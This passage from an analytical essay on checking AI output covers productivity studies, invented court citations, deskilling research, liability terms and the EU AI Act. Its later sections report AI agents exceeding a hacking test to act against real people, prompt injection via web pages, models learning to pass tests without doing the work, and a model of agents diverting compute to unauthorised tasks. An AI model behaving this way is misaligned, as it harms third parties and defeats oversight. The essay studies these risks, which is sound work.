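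METR (2026) calls these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those asked said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

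METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high. But the follow-up reports times only for whole tasks, so it can't show whether the 9% spent on checking has changed.

Any study of what happens when people stop relying on AI has the same problem. If the heaviest users refuse to work without it, researchers learn mostly about the people who depend on it least.

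METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But anyone can check the result by timing the program, so the time saving may not carry over to work that takes judgement to assess.

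### When outsiders send the work

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have little control over how much work strangers send them, whereas a company can hire reviewers or tell its staff to submit less.

AI systems can now find large numbers of security flaws in software, but a maintainer still has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. As more reports arrive, the maintainer has less time to tell reports of dangerous flaws from trivial or mistaken ones.

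Ordinary contributions create a similar burden. Afroz and co-authors, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analysed 294 repositories and found growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. The merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Maintainers may have become stricter with these contributors, or the changes may have got worse.

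Some projects have responded by making contributors do more of the checking. In a study cited by Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Such rules are hard to enforce, since a contributor can claim to have read code that they haven't. They can still help if they discourage people from submitting work they can't explain. Newman and colleagues' respondents likewise rated two kinds of help most highly: more support from their organisation for reviewing, and moving checks to the author before a change reaches a reviewer.

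### Errors that got through

Outside software, the best-known errors that people failed to catch by checking are court citations that AI invented. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said yes.

Case citations invented by AI are among the easiest errors to check. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database within minutes, needs no new knowledge to see that it isn't there, and risks a fine and public embarrassment by not looking. Many courts have dealt with filings that contain such citations, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of their decisions. These filings show that skill and personal liability don't guarantee that a professional will do even a quick and reliable check.

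A list of court decisions about AI errors doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check AI output. The uncaught error rate is a share of all outputs, but the list includes only some of the uncaught errors, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Suppose a database lists 1,000 cases. That would be one in a thousand AI-assisted documents if lawyers filed a million of them in the same period, or one in twenty if they filed 20,000.

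The list also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision. Citations that lawyers removed before filing aren't on it either, so it can't be used to calculate what share of invented citations lawyers catch.

For the same reason, growth in the list is hard to interpret. The number of entries could double because twice as many lawyers use AI, because judges and opposing lawyers have started to look for invented cases, or because lawyers have become more careless. The first two could happen even if lawyers were checking more carefully.

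Lists of this kind also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. A case either exists or doesn't, and the opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes. If an AI system cites a real case but misstates the decision, somebody has to read it to find out, and may then blame the mistake on a lawyer's bad argument. Lawyers and judges may resemble the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment, who caught most misspelled figures but missed most accounting errors. If so, the public record will overrepresent invented cases relative to misread ones.

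A court could estimate the error rate by picking filings at random and checking every citation in them, including those that looked fine. A small sample is enough to find an error if errors are common. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. By the same formula, it would take about 4,600 if one in a thousand would fail.

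A court may not need to sample filings to find invented citations, because a program can look up every case cited in every filing. Checking whether each case supports the lawyer's argument is slower, because somebody has to read the decision.

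## Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

Deciding whether a court ruling supports an argument takes legal skill, and lawyers acquire much of that skill by reading rulings. If AI does most of the reading, the people responsible for checking its work may become worse at checking. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators in 1983.

Discussions of deskilling often treat three outcomes as one. An experienced food lawyer who lets AI draft every label may lose the skill of drafting one alone, a trainee may never acquire it, and either may become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. The third matters most for calibrated distrust, and it doesn't always follow from the other two. The experienced lawyer may forget the standard wording of a nut warning but still notice immediately that a draft omits sesame.

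Researchers have mostly measured the first two outcomes. To test the third directly, they could measure how well people spot known errors in AI outputs, randomly assign half of those people to use AI for some months, and then test everyone again.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

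*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured a loss of skill by comparing examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system. There were 1,443 of these examinations. The system ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations alone. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

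The biggest problem is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

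The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations without AI a few months earlier. Yet in an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had become careless only when working without AI, their detection rate with AI should have exceeded 28.4%. So either the patients had changed or the doctors were looking less carefully both with and without AI.

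The drop was also very uneven. It was 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates, but about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so five people account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large drops at the two centres that started highest.

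*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published criticisms and adds that the number of adenomas per examination didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, which it argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by the same proportion, but the number per examination is a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas didn't fall at all, however, so if the doctors did get worse, the additional growths they missed seem to have been the less dangerous ones.

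Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such people are unlikely to change much in a few months. The researchers use this to rule out other causes of change over time, but it counts equally against the idea that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to AI support become less focused without it. Doctors could probably reverse such a lapse much faster than a real loss of skill.

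Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, measured the same outcome over three years and found no decline. Their hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. They classified doctors by whether their detection rate was above or below 25% before AI arrived.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
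|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres | One centre |
| Period with AI | About three months | Three years |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Improved among high detectors, no significant change among low detectors |
| Doctors who never used AI, for comparison | None | None |

The improvement among high detectors is harder to attribute to chance, which would tend to lower their rates. But they might have improved as much or more without the AI system. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single hospital, that the study left out beginners, and that the team included developers of the system.

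Together, the two studies make a rapid and general loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely. They provide little evidence about beginners, who are still learning the skill. A trial whose registration Syfrah (2026) reproduces should help, because it compares trainees who learn colonoscopy with and without AI. It switches the two groups after the first year and counts how many of the adenomas found by a supervising expert each trainee misses.

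Neither study measured how many adenomas doctors find among those the AI has missed, which is what matters for checking. Even a small drop in that number could be important. Suppose the AI misses 100 of 1,000 adenomas and an attentive doctor finds 70 of those. If the doctor's detection rate falls by a fifth, they find 56, and the number that nobody finds rises from 30 to 44.

### Learning something new with AI

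The best evidence on whether using AI keeps people from learning a skill comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

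The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). It finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closer than the colonoscopy studies to measuring the ability to spot AI errors. They chose its question types partly because people need the skills it tests to supervise AI-written code. But the quiz didn't ask people to review an AI's work, and they took it right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they remembered a month later.

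Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
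| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm that code was right | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI, so using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. The people who let the assistant do their checking learned least and took longest, which suggests that asking AI to verify code is a poor way to learn to verify it.

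These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood the ideas behind Trio could ask a good question about concepts, while someone who was lost had to keep pasting in error messages. The randomised comparison shows that having the assistant lowered scores on average, but not that a person in the bottom row would have scored 65% by asking different questions.

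Programmers now mostly use agents that write and test code with much less input than a chat assistant needs. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to harm learning more, because writing a question for a chat assistant at least makes people think about the task. They did this work at Anthropic, which sells such agents and so had little commercial reason to want that conclusion.

### Giving up sooner

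Checking an AI's work takes persistence as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved a series of problems, and some could use GPT-5, which had been given the right answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

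| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers, even if they were bad at fractions. The exclusions removed 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group kept its weakest members while the other group lost them. Liu and colleagues noticed this and, in the second experiment, tested people before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers then shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping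 was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment, which had fewer people, again found larger effects.

Liu and colleagues measured how well people work, and how soon they give up, just after losing help they had got used to. Their experiments don't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes. Most participants had learned fractions at school and wouldn't forget them in ten minutes. The results still matter for checking, because a user who has spent the morning getting instant answers may be less willing to spend twenty minutes reading a regulation in the afternoon. It is unknown whether the effect lasts until the next morning.

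In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used the AI. Those who mostly asked for answers (61%) solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification (27%) solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it (12%) solved 89%. People who didn't use the AI had much the same experience as the group that never had access to it, but that group solved only 77%. The 12-point difference probably reflects who chose not to use the AI, and the same kind of selection may explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

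Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to get around this by varying the price of help at random. In their experiment, 124 American graduates solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI for an object's correct position, at a low or high cost in points, which were worth money.

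All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly. From the first phase to the last, the rate rose by 1.95 correct objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. This order is consistent with help slowing learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap AI isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. At the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

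After Wu and colleagues controlled for initial ability, the number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they learned. The time they spent thinking before asking did, though only just. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. Wu and colleagues didn't assign thinking time at random, so more motivated people may have both thought for longer and learned more. The experiment measured how well people learned a skill, and the AI was always right, so it can't show whether anyone got worse at noticing errors.

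Some evidence suggests that such gaps can last. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of people training at a game, in which those who could ask AI for help whenever they liked learned less and were still behind weeks later. They knew that overusing the help was bad for them. One said it wouldn't help them win games against people later, but still used it in difficult positions.

Earlier tools mostly didn't have the effects people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. But calculators leave the user to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI will be different, which seems fair given that most of the experiments lasted less than an hour.

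### What people say about their ability to check

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Respondents stayed fairly confident that their AI-assisted solutions to harder problems were correct, but became less confident that they could prove it.

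This survey recorded how confident people said they were in checking AI output, which doesn't measure any of the three outcomes. Their confidence may fall because they have become worse at checking, or because they have seen enough AI errors to realise how hard checking is, which would be an improvement in calibration. The three rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, not all of them the same people, and there was no control group or statistical testing. The changes could easily come from differences in who replied.

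### Does better AI require more practice?

If unused skills fade, people need some practice to keep them. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, a paper mostly about liability law, proposes a formula for how much. To keep a skill constant, a person must do at least this share of the work actively:

γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a person learns from each failure, and γ is the rate at which the skill fades. Working actively means working through a case instead of just approving the AI's answer.

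The formula gives the share of work, h, that a person must do actively for learning to offset forgetting. In that share, they meet failures at the rate π and learn φ from each, so they gain φ × π × h. In the remaining share, they lose γ × (1 − h).

With φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, the person must actively do 33% of the work if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 83% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore requires more human practice, because the person has fewer failures to learn from. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox.

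Working without AI to keep the skill to check it could use up most of the time AI saves. Suppose a food lawyer has 100 labels to review each week, and each takes 30 minutes alone or ten minutes with AI. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours alone and about 17 hours with AI. If the lawyer has to review 33 labels alone and uses AI for the rest, the week's work takes about 28 hours. If the lawyer has to review 83 alone, it takes about 44.

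Bauer also calculates the share for real occupations, including 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. These figures are rough guesses, because Bauer set the formula's inputs by order of magnitude. Bauer chose a high rate of skill loss for radiology partly because of Budzyń and colleagues' result, but acknowledges that other researchers dispute it and that the paper carries a correction. The 30% failure rate for software comes from studies of security flaws in code written by early AI assistants. If that rate were 3%, the formula would give 97% for software instead of 75%.

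The paradox assumes that people learn only from AI failures, which the experiments don't support. In Wu and colleagues' study, the 75 people who never asked for AI help nearly doubled their rate, from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects a minute, without seeing any AI failures. Shen and Tamkin's control group learned Trio without any AI. Errors do seem to have helped those programmers, but the errors were their own, and people working without AI don't make fewer errors when AI improves.

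To add ordinary learning to the formula, let λ be what a person learns from actively working through a case, whether or not the AI would have failed on it. The required share becomes γ/(φπ + λ + γ). The table keeps φ = 1 and γ = 0.05.

| AI's failure rate | Learning only from failures (λ = 0) | Some ordinary learning (λ = 0.05) | More ordinary learning (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 25% | 14% |
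| 1% | 83% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 50% | 20% |

The required share still rises as AI improves, but never above γ/(λ + γ), which is 50% in the third column and 20% in the last. So if people learn a fair amount from ordinary cases, a perfect AI system would require only slightly more practice than a mediocre one.

The colonoscopy studies offer a rough test of Bauer's figure for radiology, which implies that doctors need to do 92% of their examinations without AI to keep their unaided detection from declining. In both studies, doctors did only about half without AI after it was introduced. If the figure applied to colonoscopy, unaided detection should have declined in both places, but it declined only in Poland. The comparison isn't exact, because a doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still steers the camera and looks at the screen rather than just approving an answer.

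Bauer's assumption is more plausible for the ability to spot AI errors than for skill at the task itself. The food lawyer who drafts labels alone every Friday will remember the allergen rules, but won't learn that this AI system tends to overlook sesame when a recipe lists it as tahini. The lawyer can only learn that from the system's failures, or from someone who has collected them.

Practice that exercises only manual skills may also fail to preserve the skills people most need to check an AI system. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation left airline pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the more mental ones, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. A person checking an AI system needs similar mental skills.

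### Ways to keep the skill

One remedy is regular practice without AI. A hospital can switch the system off on certain days, as the Polish centres did, and compare detection rates to see whether its doctors need more practice. This is harder to arrange when people can open the AI in a browser tab. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and after a stricter warning about 25% still did. METR's developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so they would probably dislike a weekly day without it too.

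Practice also needs feedback. A radiologist who reads scans without AI but never learns which readings were wrong may only practise the same mistakes. An employer can solve this by using old cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong. Seeded errors, which are deliberately added to the AI's outputs, would serve the same purpose during ordinary work. Under Bauer's formula, if an AI fails 1% of the time, seeding errors in another 9% of its outputs could bring the required share of active work back down from 83% to 33%, provided people learn as much from seeded errors as from real ones.

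A second approach is to change how people use AI while they work. Products can offer hints instead of complete answers. Shen and Tamkin's table and Liu and colleagues' survey responses both suggest this would help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) describe a school experiment in which students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam than students without AI, while a version that gave hints prevented this loss. But they note that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that people can get the answers from another chatbot.

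Maier and colleagues therefore tested two ways of influencing people without restricting them. In a preregistered experiment, 704 participants practised fractions with an assistant that gave general guidance by default and the full answer on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message that described how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning, and encouraged them to think about what they had understood. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback about a person's own thinking. Separately, some participants earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution.

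The message roughly halved the odds that people asked for the full answer. It also raised their odds of answering correctly by about half in a later test without AI. If people would otherwise have solved 70% of the test problems, with the message they would have solved about 78%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

This remedy is easy to provide and has good evidence for its short-term effect, but it may stop working with daily use. A message that makes people think the first time may become as easy to ignore as the notice that AI can make mistakes. The participants were also there to practise, whereas an employee with a deadline may reasonably decide to finish the job even after reading that they are learning less. Like Liu and colleagues, Maier and colleagues measured unaided performance shortly after practice, so their result doesn't show that the feedback would help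 an expert keep a skill for years or catch more AI errors.

The last reply is that people don't need to keep every skill. A mathematician who relies on a proof checker, for example, doesn't need to be able to find a gap in a proof millions of lines long. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026) similarly argues that doctors who work with AI may be redistributing their effort rather than losing skill, though it still calls for training that preserves their core abilities. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre describes the even simpler view that nobody should care about doctors' unaided skills if AI leads to more cancers being found.

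That view is reasonable where the AI is reliable, someone measures its results, and a backup exists for when it fails. It is weaker where the human check is the backup. It also applies better to some skills than others. The food lawyer can safely forget how to format a label but not which ingredients count as allergens. Programmers can look up a command's exact spelling, and Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly for that reason. They tested the skills that people still need when AI writes the code, and the AI group fell furthest behind the others in finding faults.

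## Users as the last line of defence against severe harm

Laws and contracts often assume that a person will catch the errors that other safeguards miss. The European Union's AI Act makes this assumption for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a product's safety. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist when a system meets the Act's other requirements.

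Article 14 mostly puts duties on the companies that make these systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Mentioning this bias is unusual for a law and sensible, but awareness alone is a weak remedy. Urging people to be attentive didn't slow the decline in attention over a long watch, and plausible errors still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI.

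A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule doesn't apply to police, border or asylum work, where a false match can do great harm, if European or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The baker's customs questions aren't a high-risk use, so for those the baker can rely only on the contract with the AI company.

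These contracts make the user responsible for checking. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require users to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability before using or sharing it. Users rely on output at their sole risk, and OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' fees. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf, while warning that these actions may not "operate as you intended". Users can therefore be responsible for actions they neither chose nor expected.

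OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid using output about a person to make decisions that could materially affect that person, such as decisions on credit, housing or employment, even if the user checks the output first. This is a safer rule than "verify everything", although it also depends on users obeying it.

### Responsibility without control

In 1985 David Woods, who studied how people work with computerised decision aids, described a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has to answer for a decision they can't control because they can't judge the machine's advice well enough. They may start rejecting the advice as a rule, or always accept it because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious for them.

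Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends sending a patient home. The doctor can blame the system if following it turns out to be a mistake, but has to explain the wasted bed after wrongly overruling it. The doctor's decision then depends partly on who would be blamed, not just on whether the patient is well.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

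The comparison doesn't fit every failure. The New York lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked up the cases within minutes, so it was reasonable to hold them responsible. The comparison is a better fit for the baker, who had no way to recognise the wrong answer about wheat and would still have to pay the duty.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to its human reviewer. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

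Green's criticism can hold even when the reviewer is useful. Suppose an agency's staff wrongly cut off 50 families a year from benefits. An algorithm alone would wrongly cut off 100, so the agency wouldn't use it alone. With a reviewer who catches 40 of those errors, the agency feels able to adopt it, and 60 families wrongly lose their benefits, ten more than before. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before they adopt it, including with evidence that the planned oversight works.

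### What a named person can still do

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. A family that has lost its benefits also needs someone who can review the case and reverse the decision. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators interpret European data-protection law as requiring decisions that significantly affect people to have a human reviewer with the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

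A named person also gives investigators somebody to question and courts somebody to hold liable. A manager who must answer for a system has a reason to refuse it if nobody can check its work, but this helps only if the manager has real power to refuse.

Imperfect detection can be valuable. If a system makes ten errors a year that would each kill one person, a reviewer who catches three of them saves three lives. A decision about whether to use the system should still account for the seven deaths the reviewer doesn't prevent.

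These are good reasons to keep a responsible person. But appeals, investigations and compensation mostly come after the harm, so they work best when somebody can still repair it or pay for it. A court can order an agency to restore a family's benefits, but nobody can reverse a death, and a bakery worth $200,000 can't pay for $20 million of damage.

### What distrust can do about severe harm

Some severe harm results from everyday kinds of error with higher stakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine. A user who could recognise the error has a strong reason to check for it. Other severe harm differs from everyday error in ways that make checking less useful, even for a careful user.

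**The user may notice the harm too late to undo it.** An agent can transfer money or delete a customer database before the user has read anything. A distrustful baker can prepare by setting a spending limit, keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, and making the agent ask before it pays anyone. A $500 limit works even if the baker would never have noticed the mistaken payment. Approval requests are less dependable, because the baker might have to spot one dangerous request among 500 in a month.

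**Severe harm may fall on people who never saw the output.** A conscientious user can count harm to others as their own loss, but the people at risk can't distrust a system they don't know about. They also can't rely on the operator being in control. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an incident at the institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The operators had not intended this, even though they were specialists in dangerous capabilities. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. A private user can also restrict an agent's access, but usually can't monitor it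 around the clock.

**Severe harm may come from many small decisions.** Ibrahim and colleagues warn that shared vulnerabilities can amplify failures when many institutions rely on the same AI system. Suppose 1,000 small firms each use AI to write the code that protects their customers' data, and each firm's code has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, about ten firms will have one, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. If all the firms use the same model and it gives them the same code, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 have the flaw, and an attacker who finds it can use it against every firm.

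In both cases, each of the 1,000 firms has a 1% risk of receiving flawed code, so on average ten do. Even a perfectly calibrated user therefore can't tell the two cases apart from their own outputs. A firm can choose a less common model, but it doesn't know what code the other 999 received, so somebody has to look at all the firms together.

If a user wants to cause harm, calibrated distrust makes matters worse. A fraudster who checks AI-written messages for mistakes will deceive more people, and someone trying to make a weapon has a strong reason to find the errors in the instructions. OpenAI's terms forbid harmful use, but people who intend harm are the least likely to obey them. If one in a million users of a service with 100 million users wants to cause serious harm, that is 100 people, and other users' care doesn't stop them. Only someone other than the user can stop them, for example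 by making the model refuse or by closing the account.

### Outputs that mislead by design

Most of the errors discussed so far were accidental. An output can also be misleading because of how somebody built or manipulated the system. A company could design its chatbot to favour an advertiser, or an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads. A model could also learn in training, without anyone intending it, to produce work that looks good to whoever checks it, such as code that passes every test without doing its job. Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

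A good track record is weak evidence about such a system. As calculated earlier, about 300 consecutive correct answers show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, but only if errors occur at random. A system that is accurate on ordinary questions and misleading only when a large sum is at stake would produce the same record, so the user can't use the record to distinguish it from a reliable system. Jones and colleagues found that a good record confirmed by feedback can even make a misleading answer more persuasive.

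An accidental error sometimes leaves a clue, such as an odd number or a citation that doesn't exist. A deliberately misleading answer may show fewer signs of error than a correct one, and in that case the user's d′ falls below zero. A user who checks the most suspicious answers first will then reach the misleading ones last, so selective checking does worse than checking at random.

The user can check randomly chosen answers against a source the system doesn't control. Suppose the baker checks 5% of answers this way and recognises any misleading answer among them. If the system gives 50 misleading answers, the baker has a 92% chance of catching at least one, but if it gives only one, the chance is 5%. Random checks therefore protect well against repeated deception, such as steady favouritism towards an advertiser, but poorly against a single disastrous output. To guard against that, the baker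 needs limits on what the system can do, or an independent source for the decision itself, such as the customs office's binding ruling.

### When two safeguards miss the same errors

Users are rarely the only safeguard. A company may have a filter that blocks dangerous outputs before anybody sees them. Suppose the filter misses 10% of severe errors and users, tested separately, miss 20%. If the misses are independent, 20 in 1,000 severe errors get past both. But if users tend to miss the same errors as the filter, as many as 100 in 1,000 get through.

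The table shows how the result depends on the overlap. In every row, the filter misses 100 of 1,000 severe errors and users alone would miss 200.

| Share of the filter's 100 misses that users also miss | Users' miss rate on the other 900 | Severe errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 17% | 50 |
| 100% | 11% | 100 |

A company that measured each safeguard separately would find the same 10% and 20% in every row. To find out which row applies, it has to test users on the errors that the filter missed. The filter's misses and the users' misses are likely to overlap, since a polished, plausible mistake can fool both. The same problem can weaken the two-person rule for face recognition. If each checker misses 20% of false matches independently, both miss only 4%, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph of a lookalike may make the same mistake.

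A filter can also weaken the user's check by making errors rarer. Take the checker from the earlier signal detection table, who has a d′ of 2 and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. Among 10,000 outputs with 1,000 errors, this checker catches about 460. If a filter first removes 900 of the errors, only about 1% of the remaining outputs are wrong. The checker then needs much stronger evidence before flagging an output and catches only about 10 of the remaining 100 errors, so the person adds very little to the filter.

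A checker who fears severe harm would accept more false alarms and catch more errors. The company could also give the two safeguards different evidence. For example, a filter that reads an agent's payment instruction and a person who phones the supplier are less likely to make the same mistake than two checkers who read the same text.

### A risk that firms share

If an AI failure could harm the whole economy, each firm deciding how much to spend on checking would bear only a small part of the total loss. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models what happens when many small firms face such a risk in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

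In the model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, A. The agent may divert part of it, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. It chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit from the capacity the agent uses properly and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The factor m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a common loss. If that loss has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy 20% of output, m is 0.99.

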